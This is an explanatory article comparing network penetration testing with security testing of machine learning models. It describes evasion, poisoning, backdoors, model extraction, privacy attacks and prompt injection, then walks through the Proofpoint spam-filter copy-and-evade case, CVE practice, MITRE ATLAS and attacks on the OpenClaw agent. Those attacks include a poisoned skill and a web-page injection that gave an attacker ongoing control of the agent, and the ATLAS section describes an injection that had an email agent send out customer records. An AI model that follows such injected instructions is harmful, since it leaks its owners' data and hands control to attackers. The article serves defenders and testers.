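# Security Testing of Machine Learning Models Compared with Penetration Testing: MITRE ATLAS, SecML and the Limits of Tools

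## What a penetration test examines and how machine learning models are attacked

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system, run within agreed limits, that shows which weaknesses an attacker could exploit and with what consequences. The tester looks for ways in, such as a server that nobody has updated, a guessable password, or a web form that passes a visitor's text straight to a database. Machine learning models add a different kind of weakness. A model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data, and an attacker can often make it fail without breaking into anything, by sending it the same kind of input that other users send, such as a photograph, an email or a question. Researchers call the study of these attacks adversarial machine learning.

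The two kinds of testing overlap, since a model runs on ordinary servers and sits behind ordinary passwords, and a thief who takes over the server has the model as well. They part company over what the tester attacks, what counts as a success and what the owner can do about it afterwards. (The use of AI to attack ordinary networks is a different subject.)

### The stages of a penetration test

*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) divides a penetration test into four phases: planning, discovery, attack and reporting. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued the guide as Special Publication 800-115. It remains a common reference, although many of the tools it lists are long out of date.

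During planning, before any attack takes place, the testers and the organisation write down the rules of engagement. These list the network addresses of the machines the testers may attack and identify any they must leave alone, such as a payroll database if an outage would cost too much. They also specify which techniques the testers may use, at what hours, and whom they call if something breaks. If some of the systems are on another company's network, that company usually has to consent in writing too. The document protects the organisation from accidents and the testers from accusations that they exceeded their brief.

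Discovery begins with reconnaissance, in which testers collect machine names from public registration records and staff names from the organisation's web pages. They also probe each machine for open ports, the numbered channels on which it accepts connections. Many programs send their version number to anyone who connects. The testers then check these findings against databases of known weaknesses and their own experience. Checking by hand is slower than using a scanner, but it can find obscure flaws that the scanner misses.

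In the attack phase, testers try to exploit the weaknesses on their list. For example, a shop's website may find an order by pasting the customer's entry into a database command. A tester enters a fragment of SQL, the database's command language, instead of an order number. If the database runs the fragment, the weakness is real, and the tester may be able to read other customers' records. A password in those records may open a second machine, and an ordinary account on that machine may lead to an administrator's account, so testers usually return to discovery from each new position. Most penetration tests look for such combinations, according to Scarfone and colleagues, because several flaws together can give more access than any one of them. The combination also provides evidence of the harm an attacker could do. Testers can agree in advance to stop before a step that would do damage, once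 they have shown that the damage is possible.

The final report describes each vulnerability, rates its risk and recommends a repair. A good report also addresses the root cause. For example, a software update may be missing because the organisation has no routine for installing updates. The owner tries the repair on a test system, installs it, and has the testers attack again. Scarfone and colleagues say this retest verifies the repair only if it copies the original test exactly. That is a reasonable demand for the flaws they list, which include wrong settings, missing checks on input, wrong file permissions and buffer overflows (where a program accepts more data than it has room for, and the excess can run as code). Each of these is a mistake at a definite place in the code or configuration that someone can find and correct.

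### Scanners, red teams and a shared vocabulary

A penetration test differs from a vulnerability scan, though people often confuse the two. A scanner identifies the software on each machine and matches it against a stored list of known flaws. It is quick and covers many machines, but it shows only that a flaw may exist, and it raises many false alarms. Because it rates each flaw separately, it can miss that several flaws rated "low" together give an attacker a serious way in. It also lacks context. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of a scanner that marks down a file server for sending passwords unencrypted, even though the server is open to the public and uses no passwords.

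Red teaming, in the cybersecurity sense, goes further than a penetration test. A red team acts as a realistic adversary with a goal, such as reaching a particular database unnoticed. *Offensive Security for AI Systems* (Harguess and Ward, 2025) arranges three activities by depth: a broad vulnerability assessment with automated tools, a penetration test that exploits flaws within a defined scope, and a red team engagement that simulates an attacker from first contact to final objective. Red teams often test the defenders as well. Scarfone and colleagues describe a closely related practice, covert testing, in which senior management knows about the attack but the IT staff do not. Covert testers tend to take the easiest way in and then show how much harm could follow. They leave many vulnerabilities unfound because the exercise is not meant to produce a full list.

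Testers also use shared public references to describe vulnerabilities. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier is a standard name for one specific vulnerability in a product, so that vendors, scanner makers and testers can refer to the same flaw. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10, and NIST's National Vulnerability Database publishes these scores for CVE entries. Both schemes require a distinct flaw in an identifiable product.

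ATT&CK catalogues the observed behaviour of real attackers rather than flaws. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, compiles it and sorts the behaviour into tactics, which are an attacker's aims at each stage (such as getting initial access), and techniques, which are the methods of reaching them (such as a phishing email). The October 2026 version contains 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Testers use it for adversary emulation, in which they repeat attackers' documented behaviour. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that ATT&CK is a vocabulary and not a testing method, so testers who use it to ground a test in realistic behaviour still have to design the test. MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a counterpart for attacks on AI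 systems.

### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

A programmer who builds a spam filter by hand writes rules, such as blocking a particular sender or any message that contains a certain phrase. A machine learning engineer instead writes a general formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and collects emails that people have already labelled as spam or legitimate. Training searches for parameter values that make the formula's answers agree with the labels. The model is a function f with parameters θ, and training chooses θ to minimise the average loss L(f(x; θ), y) over the examples, where x is an email, y is its correct label, and L grows as the answer gets worse. After training, the engineer deploys the model to classify emails that nobody has labelled.

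The trained model can be very accurate and still contain no rule that anyone wrote or could point to. A large neural network may have billions of parameters, and its classification of one email depends on very many of them at once. Training shapes the model's behaviour only through the examples in the training data, so nobody has specified what the model should do with an attacker's carefully constructed input that resembles none of them. Developers train language models in much the same way, except that the main task is to predict the next piece of a text. They then train the models further on sample answers and human preferences.

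An image classifier with fixed parameters normally gives the same answer to the same image every time, so Harguess and Ward's contrast between the deterministic failures of traditional software and the non-deterministic failures of AI is a little too simple. A chatbot's answers vary because the software usually picks each word partly at random, and because they depend on the earlier conversation and on any documents the system has fetched. In both systems, a small change to the input can change the output in a way that no specification predicts.

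### How attackers reach a model

Any test of a model needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Knowledge matters a great deal here. In white-box testing the tester has full access to the model's parameters; in black-box testing the tester sees only inputs and outputs, like a customer of an online service. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's classification of these attacks, place a range of grey-box cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its parameters. Black-box attacks are closer to what an outsider can really do. White-box attacks assume a very well-informed opponent, and testers run them anyway, to see how the model holds up in the worst case. (The terms "white hat" and "black hat" testing in the NIST guide of 2008 mean something else, namely whether the IT staff know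 about the test.)

An attacker's goals can be classified under the three headings of ordinary computer security: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (the system does what its owner intends) and availability (the system works when people need it). Vassilev and colleagues follow the custom of their field and write "privacy" where a network specialist would write "confidentiality".

**Evasion.** An evasion attack changes an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output, which harms integrity. In one well-known experiment, researchers stuck black and white stickers on road signs and a classifier misread the signs. An attacker with white-box access can calculate from the model how to shift each pixel so that the loss rises fastest, take a small step in that direction and repeat, while keeping the total change δ within a perturbation budget, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. An attacker with black-box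 access has to estimate the direction from the model's outputs, which typically takes fewer than 1,000 queries with recent methods, or calculate the change on a substitute model. A change calculated on a substitute often also works on the target.

Real attackers may not use these mathematical methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any optimisation. A tester who ran only the mathematical attacks could have rated the detector highly and missed the methods attackers were actually using.

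A **poisoning** attack corrupts training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to teach Google's spam filter to let later malicious messages through, which is an attack on integrity. Poisoning can also harm availability. In an early experiment, researchers trained a spam filter on spam stuffed with words from legitimate mail, and the filter then blocked more genuine messages. A backdoor is a more selective form of poisoning. The attacker adds a small patch and a false label to some training images, and the finished model gives that label to any image with the patch. An ordinary accuracy check on clean images is unlikely to reveal the backdoor, and a tester who sees only the finished model cannot observe the attack itself, which took place earlier.

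In **model extraction**, the attacker breaches a model's confidentiality by building a working copy from its answers to queries. For the simplest models, this takes only school algebra. A logistic regression turns n input numbers x into a probability p such that log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b. The attacker chooses x and the service returns p, so each query gives one linear equation in n + 1 unknowns (the n weights w and the constant b), and n + 1 suitably chosen queries are enough to solve for them all. For neural networks, Vassilev and colleagues cite a finding that exact extraction is impossible, so attackers have to settle for a different model that does about as well at the same task. Attackers often use such a copy to run white-box attacks, then send the results to the original.

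**Privacy attacks** recover information about the training data, so they also breach confidentiality. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training set. Models tend to have a lower loss on examples from their training data, so in a simple attack, the attacker computes the model's loss on the record and infers that it was in the training set if the loss is below a threshold. If the training set came from a study of patients with a rare disease, this discloses the person's diagnosis. Language models can leak training data more directly. Some, when given the opening words of a text from the training data, have completed it with email addresses, phone numbers or locations.

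**Prompt injection** places text in a language model's input that the model follows as an instruction. The user may type the text (direct injection), or it may be in a document or web page that the model reads (indirect injection). For example, a stranger could email an assistant that handles its owner's mail and include an instruction to send similar messages to everyone in the address book. If the assistant follows it, the injection spreads like a computer worm. Other injected instructions could make the assistant leak private files, falsify a summary or get stuck on an endless task, so prompt injection can harm confidentiality, integrity or availability.

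Vassilev and colleagues attribute the weakness to instructions and data reaching the model through one channel, and they compare it to SQL injection. The causes are similar, but SQL injection is easier to prevent. A programmer can stop the attack on the shop's website by sending the command and the customer's entry to the database separately, whereas language models offer no comparably firm separation.

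For systems that generate text or images, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse, an aim outside the three headings, in which the user gets around the developer's restrictions on the output. Such an attack is commonly called a jailbreak. Someone who talks a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon may not have stolen a secret or disrupted a service, but the explanation puts people other than the user and the owner at risk.

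### The two meanings of "red teaming"

Much of what AI companies call red teaming is a search for jailbreaks. The name causes confusion because in cybersecurity it means playing a realistic adversary with a goal, while in AI it often means any adversarial probing of a model. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, traced the term from American military simulations of the Cold War, in which red stood for the enemy, to cybersecurity and then to AI. A public contest at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023 prompted CSET's article. Thousands of people signed up to make eight language models misbehave, for instance by giving a wrong answer to a mathematics problem or revealing a fictitious credit card number. The participants attacked mainly by typing prompts, which some experts thought was closer to stress testing than to red teaming.

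The broad sense of "red teaming" has since become accepted. The glossary by Vassilev and colleagues defines AI red teaming as a structured effort, often using adversarial methods, to find flaws in an AI system, including undesirable behaviour. When a company announces that a red team tested its model, it may therefore mean that skilled intruders tried to steal the model or that contractors spent a week testing it with prompts. The announcement is of little use to a buyer unless the company specifies which kind of test was done.

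### Five questions for comparing the tests

| Question | Penetration test of a network or application | Security test of a model |
|---|---|---|
| What is the target? | Code, settings, accounts and machines | Behaviour learned from data, and the data itself |
| Where does the attacker get in? | Through a flaw that gives access the attacker should not have | Often through an input that anyone may send |
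| What is the evidence of success? | Control of a machine, exposed data, a halted service | Wrong or harmful outputs, often counted over many attempts |
| Does the attack repeat? | Usually, on systems with the same flaw | At some rate, which can shift with wording, context or retraining |
| What does a repair look like? | Correct the flaw, then repeat the same test | Retrain, filter inputs or limit what the model can do; variants may still work |

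These answers are provisional, and real cases do not fit any of them perfectly. The point of entry separates the two kinds of attack less clearly than the table suggests, because SQL injection also arrives through a form that anyone may fill in. The difference is that SQL injection submits a command where the website's designer expected an order number, whereas a photograph of a sign with stickers on it is still the type of input the model was designed to accept. Repeatability does not fully separate them either, because some conventional exploits depend on split-second timing and fail on most attempts.

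Proving that an attack succeeded is even harder. Models make many mistakes without being attacked, so a wrong output alone does not prove a breach. Allahbakhsh and colleagues have proposed a new definition of penetration to address this.

The two practices probably differ most in how flaws are repaired. One of the better defences against evasion is adversarial training, in which the developer generates attacked inputs during training and adds them to the data with their correct labels. This makes a model more resistant but usually less accurate on ordinary inputs, and it doesn't guarantee protection against a stronger attack. Vassilev and colleagues observe that developers tend to adopt such defences because they appear to work in practice, without proof that they are secure. Repeating the original test exactly is enough to confirm a patch on a server, but it is weak evidence that a model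 has been repaired, because the retrained model may classify the old adversarial image correctly and fail on one that differs from it by a few pixels.

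## The Proofpoint email filter: a model copied, evaded and given a vulnerability number

In 2019 Will Pearce and Nick Landers, security testers at Silent Break Security, built a copy of the spam model in Proofpoint Email Protection, a commercial filter that companies place in front of their mail servers. They used the copy to find words that made the real model rate a malicious email as safer. They presented the attack on 7 September at DerbyCon, an American hacker conference, although the abstract of their talk, *42* (2019), is mainly about how red teams could use machine learning in their own work. In March 2020 MITRE gave the attack a CVE identifier, CVE-2019-20634. The identifier fits the part of the attack that is an ordinary leak with an ordinary repair, but it fits the rest badly.

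### From a bounced email to a copy of the filter

Proofpoint's filter scored each incoming email and wrote the scores into the header, the block of technical lines that mail programs normally hide. Customers used those lines to see how the filter had rated an email, but outsiders could sometimes get them too, by writing to a nonexistent address at a company that had not set the filter to check addresses. The filter scored the email and passed it on to the company's mail server, which returned it to the sender with the scores still in the header. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) lists these bounce messages as a condition of the attack.

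Each email that comes back this way is a training example, because the attacker knows both its text and the filter's score for it. Pearce and Landers (2019), in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, the introduction to their published code, describe stealing scored datasets and making a "copy-cat model" from them. The header contained several scores. According to PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, which reprints the case from MITRE ATLAS, the testers chose one named mlxlogscore because it correlated with the spam and phishing scores. It generally ran from 1 to 999, and a higher score meant a safer email.

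They then turned each email into a "bag of words", a list of its words that ignores their order, and trained a small neural network to predict Proofpoint's score from that list. The copy only had to be roughly right about which words raise the score and which lower it, so the testers did not need to recover Proofpoint's parameters or know what type of model the company used. The Adversarial ML Threat Matrix's *Case Studies Page*, from the project that became ATLAS, classes the copy as a lower-fidelity "replication" that is useful for reconnaissance.

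With the copy on their own computer, Pearce and Landers could search for influential words without sending any more email. Words that earned good scores included "calculation", "asset" and "tyson", while "software", "99" and "unsub" earned bad ones. The copy was worth building because it revealed words, such as "tyson", that hardly anyone would have guessed. The testers then used what they had learned to write malicious emails, and the real filter gave those emails better scores.

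This last step depends on transfer, the tendency of an input that fools one model to fool another. A copy trained on the original's answers learns many of the same associations between words and scores, including accidental ones. Transfer can fail where the copy is wrong, but an attacker who still receives headers can check each new email against the real filter. The same approach worked on translation, a much harder task. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained an imitation of commercial translation services on their public output and used it to write sentences that made Google Translate and Systran change chosen words, drop sentences or produce vulgar text. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) reported from the company's own experience that attackers steal a model as a step towards evading it.

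### What Proofpoint could remove

A conventional penetration tester would recognise the leaked score as information disclosure, because the system sends strangers an internal value they have no need to see. Proofpoint recommended that customers turn on Recipient Verification, which makes the filter refuse mail for addresses that do not exist, so no bounce message carries the header out. Customers could also stop adding the header, which the company said would not make the filter less effective. For this part of the attack, a tester can confirm either fix just by repeating the original test, which means writing to a made-up address and reading what comes back.

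Neither setting alters the model. Its decision boundary, which separates the emails it accepts from those it rejects, remains as training set it, and "calculation" still counts in an email's favour until Proofpoint changes the model. The testers had also already published the scored datasets as part of their code, so switching off the header could not withdraw them.

Hiding the score makes a new copy of the model harder to build. *Zen and the Art of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Pearce and Severi, 2021) ranks a label alone as good for an attacker, a label with a score as better, and scores for several labels as best. A filter without the header still delivers or blocks each email, and anyone with a mailbox behind the same product can see which. A whole-number score between 1 and 999 can give almost 10 bits of information (log₂ 999 ≈ 9.96), whereas seeing whether an email was delivered gives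 at most one. The attacker therefore needs more emails, perhaps many more, but can still build a copy.

Proofpoint considered the danger small. It updates its spam rules every five minutes, so a copy soon goes out of date, and the vast majority of its customers also run a second engine that updates in real time for each recipient. The model that Pearce and Landers copied detects only spam, and other parts of the product handle viruses and malware. Most importantly, the company said that mlxlogscore is an interim score that the product does not use directly to block anything.

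That objection has some force, even from a company with an obvious interest in a low rating. The Threat Matrix page bases its claim that the testers bypassed the filter on their emails' better scores, and it gives no count of emails delivered. A better interim score presumably helps an email get through, but it does not show that the email reached an inbox. The case is good evidence that an easily built copy can reveal how to move a commercial model's score, but much weaker evidence about how much malicious mail would have reached Proofpoint's customers.

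### One entry for a product, another for a whole method

The attack fits awkwardly into the form used for its official record, MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*. The fields for vendor, product, version and type of problem contain "n/a", although the description names Proofpoint Email Protection and gives a cut-off date of 8 September 2019, the day after the talk. MITRE rated the severity at 3.7 out of 10, with a low impact on confidentiality and none on integrity or availability. That is fair for the leaked score, but the description gives the attacker's goal as delivering malicious emails, and a filter that lets them through has suffered a loss of integrity.

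A CVE entry can also carry a category from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of flaw. In NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), NIST filed this entry under "Incorrect Comparison", which is meant for programs that compare two things wrongly and describes neither the leak nor the copying.

Eleven days before MITRE published that record, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, issued note VU#425163. The note covers every neural network classifier trained by gradient descent, the usual method, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. Given an input that such a network labels one way, an attacker can find another input, within some set distance of the first, that the network labels quite differently. CERT/CC calls this a vulnerability in the algorithm.

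CERT/CC describes ε as "arbitrary", which is too strong if it means "however small". A neural network's scores normally change continuously with its input, so unless x lies exactly on the decision boundary, every input close enough to x gets the same label. Experiments support the weaker claim that the boundary is often so close to x that a person would not notice, or would not care about, the change needed to cross it. In an email, that change might be a dozen extra words at the bottom.

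CERT/CC named no vendor, left every field of the severity rating blank and entered a score of 0. The harm depends on what the classifier controls. CERT/CC's examples include a speech recogniser that transcribes a recording as whatever the attacker chooses, and a Tesla that changed lanes on a closed course because of stickers on the road. The attacks took from seconds to weeks of computing on ordinary machines. CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution and recommended adversarial training together with defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that one can fail without disaster.

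A Proofpoint customer could act on the CVE entry in an afternoon. The CERT/CC note comes closer to describing the lasting problem, but the customer could not tell whether it applied to the filter. Although the testers' copy was a neural network, the original may not have been, and CERT/CC itself complained that vendors tend not to disclose which algorithms they use.

### What a CVE can record about a model

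A CVE entry is most useful when it identifies a product, lists the affected versions and gives users an action to take. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* therefore proposes two questions for anyone seeking a CVE identifier for a model: whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaches security, and whether an identifier would help users of that model fix something or only repeat that a known attack works on models in general.

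NVIDIA answers no to both in almost every case. It blames model extraction on applications that allow unlimited queries or return too much detail, and it blames malicious code in a model file on the framework that loads and runs it. It makes an exception for a model deliberately backdoored through poisoned training data, because users can identify those weights and stop using them. NVIDIA publishes models as well as software, so it has an interest in where the responsibility falls, but its argument fits half of the Proofpoint case well, because the application returned too much detail in the header and customers could change a setting.

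The argument is less convincing about evasion. NVIDIA holds that a fooled model has only applied its parameters as trained, and that the application around it should have detected or limited hostile inputs. That is reasonable advice for a photo-sorting app, but a spam filter's job is to detect hostile inputs, and CERT/CC points out that security tools meet them in their normal work. If a few added words carry spam past the filter, the product has failed at its intended function, so the answer to NVIDIA's first question is yes. The evasion stays off the CVE list because of the second question, as there is no corrected version for users to install.

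### Weaknesses that nobody can patch

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, accept that many weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. Researchers have studied adversarial examples against image classifiers for over a decade with little progress on preventing them, whereas a small code change can often fix a conventional vulnerability. Some people conclude that AI systems differ in kind from other software and want separate centres to coordinate the disclosure of AI flaws.

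Sinha and colleagues reply that cybersecurity has long had unpatchable vulnerabilities too. One of their examples is Spectre, a family of attacks on modern processors. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions a program will need next and runs them early. When the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its fast memory, and another program can use them to work out secret data. Manufacturers cannot simply remove the guessing, because much of the processor's speed depends on it.

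Their other example is the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to announce which internet addresses they can reach. BGP has no built-in check that an announcement is true, so a false one can divert other people's traffic. Too much of the internet depends on the protocol for anyone to replace it. In both cases engineers patch known exploits, add safeguards that make attacks harder, and rely on layers of defence.

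Spectre is a counterexample to the claim that a weakness without a patch lies outside ordinary security work. But layered defenses may not protect models as well as they protect processors, because a Spectre attacker generally needs to run code on the victim's machine, while a spammer only needs to send email and can send a million messages.

A second filter adds less protection when the evasions that work on the first transfer to it. If two filters each miss 10% of an attacker's emails and the misses are independent, 1% of the emails get past both. But if the two models learned from similar mail, the words that get an email past one will often get it past the other, and the share could be as high as 10%. A layer that works on another principle, such as a check that the sender's address is genuine, is probably worth more than another model of the same kind. Proofpoint's answer to Pearce and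 Landers was a layered defence, and its strength depends on how much the second engine's way of classifying email differs from the first's.

Sinha and colleagues are more hopeful about AI than about BGP, because AI developers have not yet committed to insecure designs and could still agree on safer ones. This is plausible for the software around a model, but less so for language models that take in instructions and data through a single channel, because developers have already built many products on them.

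For record-keeping, they propose treating an unpatchable weakness as a class and each implementation of the attack as a separate vulnerability, following the model of CWE and CVE. Prompt injection is already recorded in roughly this way. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* reproduces the class entry, CWE-1427, which covers applications that pass trusted and untrusted text to a language model without distinguishing them. GCVE's *CWE-1427* includes a specific case, in which an attacker could use prompt injection to read a private issue in GitLab, a service where programmers store code and discuss bugs. The entry lists the affected versions, and GitLab's customers could fix that vulnerability by upgrading to 17.6.5, 17.7.4 or 17.8.2, depending on which version they ran, although the class of weakness would remain.

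The boundaries between classes of weakness are still unsettled. According to CWE-1427, jailbreaks and some indirect injections may have a different root cause and belong in another class. The numbering authorities would also need a rule for counting vulnerabilities. Two differently worded prompts that make the same model misbehave might count as one vulnerability or two, and a developer who blocks one wording may leave the other working.

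Disclosure is harder too. Testers who find a conventional flaw usually tell the vendor privately and publish after the repair. When no repair is expected, there is no natural date for publication, and if the developer has released the model's weights, nobody can recall the copies already in use. Sinha and colleagues suggest longer timelines and coordination among more parties for such cases.

### CVE practice in 2026

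The organisations that assign identifiers mostly agree with NVIDIA that flaws in applications should be listed and the behaviour of models should not. On 1 October 2025, the CVE Board (2025) discussed a draft playbook on AI-enabled products, which covers prompt injection and flaws in how software loads model files. The working group that wrote it stressed that most problems arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves. A parallel group reviews proposals for new AI-related classes in the CWE catalogue, according to Cisco.

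OpenAI (2025) can assign CVE identifiers for its own products. Its November 2025 policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems with model behaviour, which have separate reporting channels. The company generally assigns identifiers for problems in software it distributes but not for problems on its own servers. Under these rules, a leak like Proofpoint's in a model that OpenAI hosts would probably not get a CVE number, even if the company agreed that it was a security flaw and fixed it.

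Much of the CVE Program's public discussion in 2026 has been about the number of flaws that AI tools are finding in ordinary software. The CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026) record that more than 700 people from 70 countries registered for a forum on the subject in July. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026), Jerry Gamblin of Cisco counted an average of 174 new entries a day in the early months of 2026, compared with 132 in 2025. With so many entries, it has become normal to discuss leaving some flaws unrepaired in conventional software too. Cybersecurity Dive reported that an official involved in the programme said at the hacker conference DEF CON that not all vulnerabilities matter.

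Other registries include attacks that the CVE list leaves out. The Proofpoint attack has a case number in ATLAS and another in the AI Vulnerability Database, AVID-2023-V009 (AVID, 2023). A tester who finds no CVE entries for a hosted model has learned very little about its security, because the company that runs the model may never assign identifiers to the attacks most likely to work on it.

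## MITRE ATLAS and its investigation of the OpenClaw agent

MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) is a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, and the Proofpoint attack is one of its oldest entries. It consists of a website and a data file that describe attackers' methods, past attacks and defences. Unlike a scanner, ATLAS does not inspect or attack anything, so testers have to supply their own attacks.

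Many ATLAS entries describe attacks that never got a CVE identifier. In 2025, for example, the security company Lumia showed that an attacker with access to someone's computer could take login tokens from the memory of the Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot desktop apps, and then read the victim's conversations. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) gives the attack a number and summarises the vendors' replies. Anthropic filed the report as informational because the attack is local, Microsoft said it bypassed no security boundary that would merit a CVE, and OpenAI said that any patch was up to Microsoft.

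### What the knowledge base contains

ATLAS began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE built with Microsoft and other contributors, according to *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a CyberDefenders guide for security analysts. ATLAS has the same layout as ATT&CK, with techniques listed in a column under each tactic. It had 16 tactics, 30 techniques and 13 case studies when its website opened in June 2021, according to MITRE's release note (2021). By September 2025, it had 66 techniques and 33 case studies.

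The July 2026 release still has 16 tactics but now has at least 60 case studies. *What is MITRE ATLAS?*, an August 2026 page by the security company Expel, reports 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques. Many of the additions concern agents, which are language models that can act through tools such as email or a command line. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) attributes more than 45 of the new techniques and sub-techniques, and more than 20 of the case studies, to one project involving 16 companies.

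An ATLAS case study splits an attack into steps and tags each one with a technique. In one example, researchers at the security company Zenity built a customer service agent in 2025 with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, modelled on one that the consultancy McKinsey had built, and attacked it by email. They first sent prompt injections that made the agent reveal its data sources and tools, then one that made it fetch private customer records and email them out. The attacker's aim in that last step is a tactic, Exfiltration, and the method is a technique, "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation". ATLAS also lists mitigations, such as requiring a person to approve an agent's actions.

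### The two tactics that ATT&CK lacks

Fourteen of the tactics have a counterpart in ATT&CK. The two exceptions, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, cover steps in attacking a model that a network tester would hardly recognise as an attack.

In ATLAS, AI Model Access is the attacker's aim of gaining some way to reach the model. The access can be white-box, through an online interface, or through a product that contains the model. It can also be physical, such as being able to place something in front of the camera that supplies the model's images. A network monitor would not flag someone for signing up for a service and sending it questions, but in ATLAS this can already be a stage of an attack.

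In AI Attack Staging, the attacker prepares an attack for a particular model. The attacker may train a copy of the target, poison its data, or craft adversarial inputs. Pearce and Landers did this when they searched their copy of the Proofpoint filter for influential words. Much of this work happens on the attacker's own computer, where the defender cannot observe it, and MITRE notes that this makes such techniques hard to mitigate.

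An attacker may need both ordinary ATT&CK techniques and techniques aimed at the model. In a 2020 exercise, Microsoft's AI red team tried to disrupt one of the company's own cloud services. The team used ordinary ATT&CK techniques to find a valid account and take data out. Between those two steps, it prepared inputs to mislead a model, first offline and then against the live service.

ATLAS and ATT&CK now overlap more than they did. ATT&CK version 20, which MITRE released on 13 October 2026, added techniques that target or use AI. The Japanese news report *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026) lists prompt injection and data theft through AI agents among them. A tester whose target includes an agent now has to check both knowledge bases, and may find similar behaviour under two different identifiers.

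### How strong the evidence is

Since September 2025, MITRE has graded each technique by "maturity". A technique is Feasible if it has worked in a research setting, Demonstrated if it has worked in a red team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system, and Realized if a real attacker has used it in an incident. Website users can filter the matrix by these grades.

The grades measure documented evidence, not difficulty or danger. For example, ATLAS includes a sub-technique for reading the target organisation's technical blogs to learn which models it uses. Anyone can do this, and attackers very probably do, but its grade in the July release is only Feasible, presumably because nobody has published a case in which an attacker was seen doing it.

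MITRE also labels each case study as an incident or an exercise. Of the first 59 cases, 18 are incidents and 41 are exercises, which are demonstrations by researchers or companies' own tests. CyberDefenders calls the case studies "real attacks on real systems", which is accurate only if demonstrations count as attacks. The proportions also depend on who publishes, because security researchers build their reputations by describing attacks, while criminals don't disclose theirs and victims often don't either.

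Some of the incidents were costly. Two people in China got past a tax office's facial recognition with a hijacked camera feed and collected $77 million through false invoices. A man in the United States wore wigs to match the photographs on forged driving licences, passed an automated identity check and received at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits. Other incidents did little or no harm. In July 2025 someone slipped instructions to delete users' files into an Amazon coding assistant, and Amazon distributed them in an official release, but a syntax error kept the code from running. In another incident, malware carried a prompt injection against AI malware detectors, but the injection failed on every model the researchers tried.

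In about half of the 18 incidents, the attackers stole passwords, hid malware in software packages or model files, or used a language model as a component of otherwise ordinary malware, rather than working through a model's inputs. A test that covers only the model would miss all of these.

### Four attacks on OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a personal assistant that people run on their own computers. The owner writes to it through chat apps such as WhatsApp or Slack, and it carries out tasks with "skills", add-ons that anyone can publish in an online registry. One skill lets it run commands in the bash command line. The assistant was called ClawdBot until early 2026. Security researchers quickly took an interest in it because it gave a language model access to its owner's passwords and placed few restrictions on it. On 9 February, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of four attacks, the latest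 of which was six days old.

The first, on 25 January, needed little skill. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher, used Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet, to find hundreds of OpenClaw control pages that strangers could reach. Some had no login, and a configuration mistake let him bypass the login on others. Through these pages he found the agents' settings files, which contained credentials for Slack, Telegram and other services. He could also type requests into the chat window. On at least one machine the agent ran his commands as root, the account with unlimited rights, although it did so inside a container, which limits what a program can reach.

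O'Reilly was also behind the second attack, a day later, in which he published a skill with a hidden instruction.

The third came from researchers at DepthFirst on 1 February. OpenClaw's gateway, the program that controls the agent, was supposed to accept connections only from the owner's computer. DepthFirst got around this with a web link. When the owner clicked it, a script ran in the browser on that computer, stole the login token and connected to the gateway. It then changed the agent's settings so that the agent ran commands outside its container without asking for confirmation. The whole attack took milliseconds. None of the steps that MITRE describes depended on fooling the language model, and a conventional penetration tester would recognise that most of them exploit web application flaws. The vulnerability is listed as CVE-2026-25253.

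In the fourth attack, on 3 February, the security company HiddenLayer put a prompt injection on a web page. The text imitated the markers OpenClaw uses to structure the model's input, so the model treated the page's instructions as legitimate and ran a script. The script added instructions to the agent's future system prompts (the text a model reads before each conversation). From then on, the agent took new commands from HiddenLayer's server.

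MITRE's report calls these "critical incidents", but the database labels all four as exercises. That label is not limited to authorised tests. O'Reilly opened strangers' control pages, and strangers installed his skill, presumably without having agreed to any rules of engagement.

### The poisoned skill, step by step

The table below matches the steps of O'Reilly's second attack to the closest techniques and mitigations in MITRE's report. He stopped after the third step and used his access only to warn people, so the last row shows what a criminal could have done next.

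| Step | Tactic | Technique | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a skill with a hidden instruction in the registry | Initial Access | AI Supply Chain Compromise: AI Software | Limit the permissions of the agent's tools |
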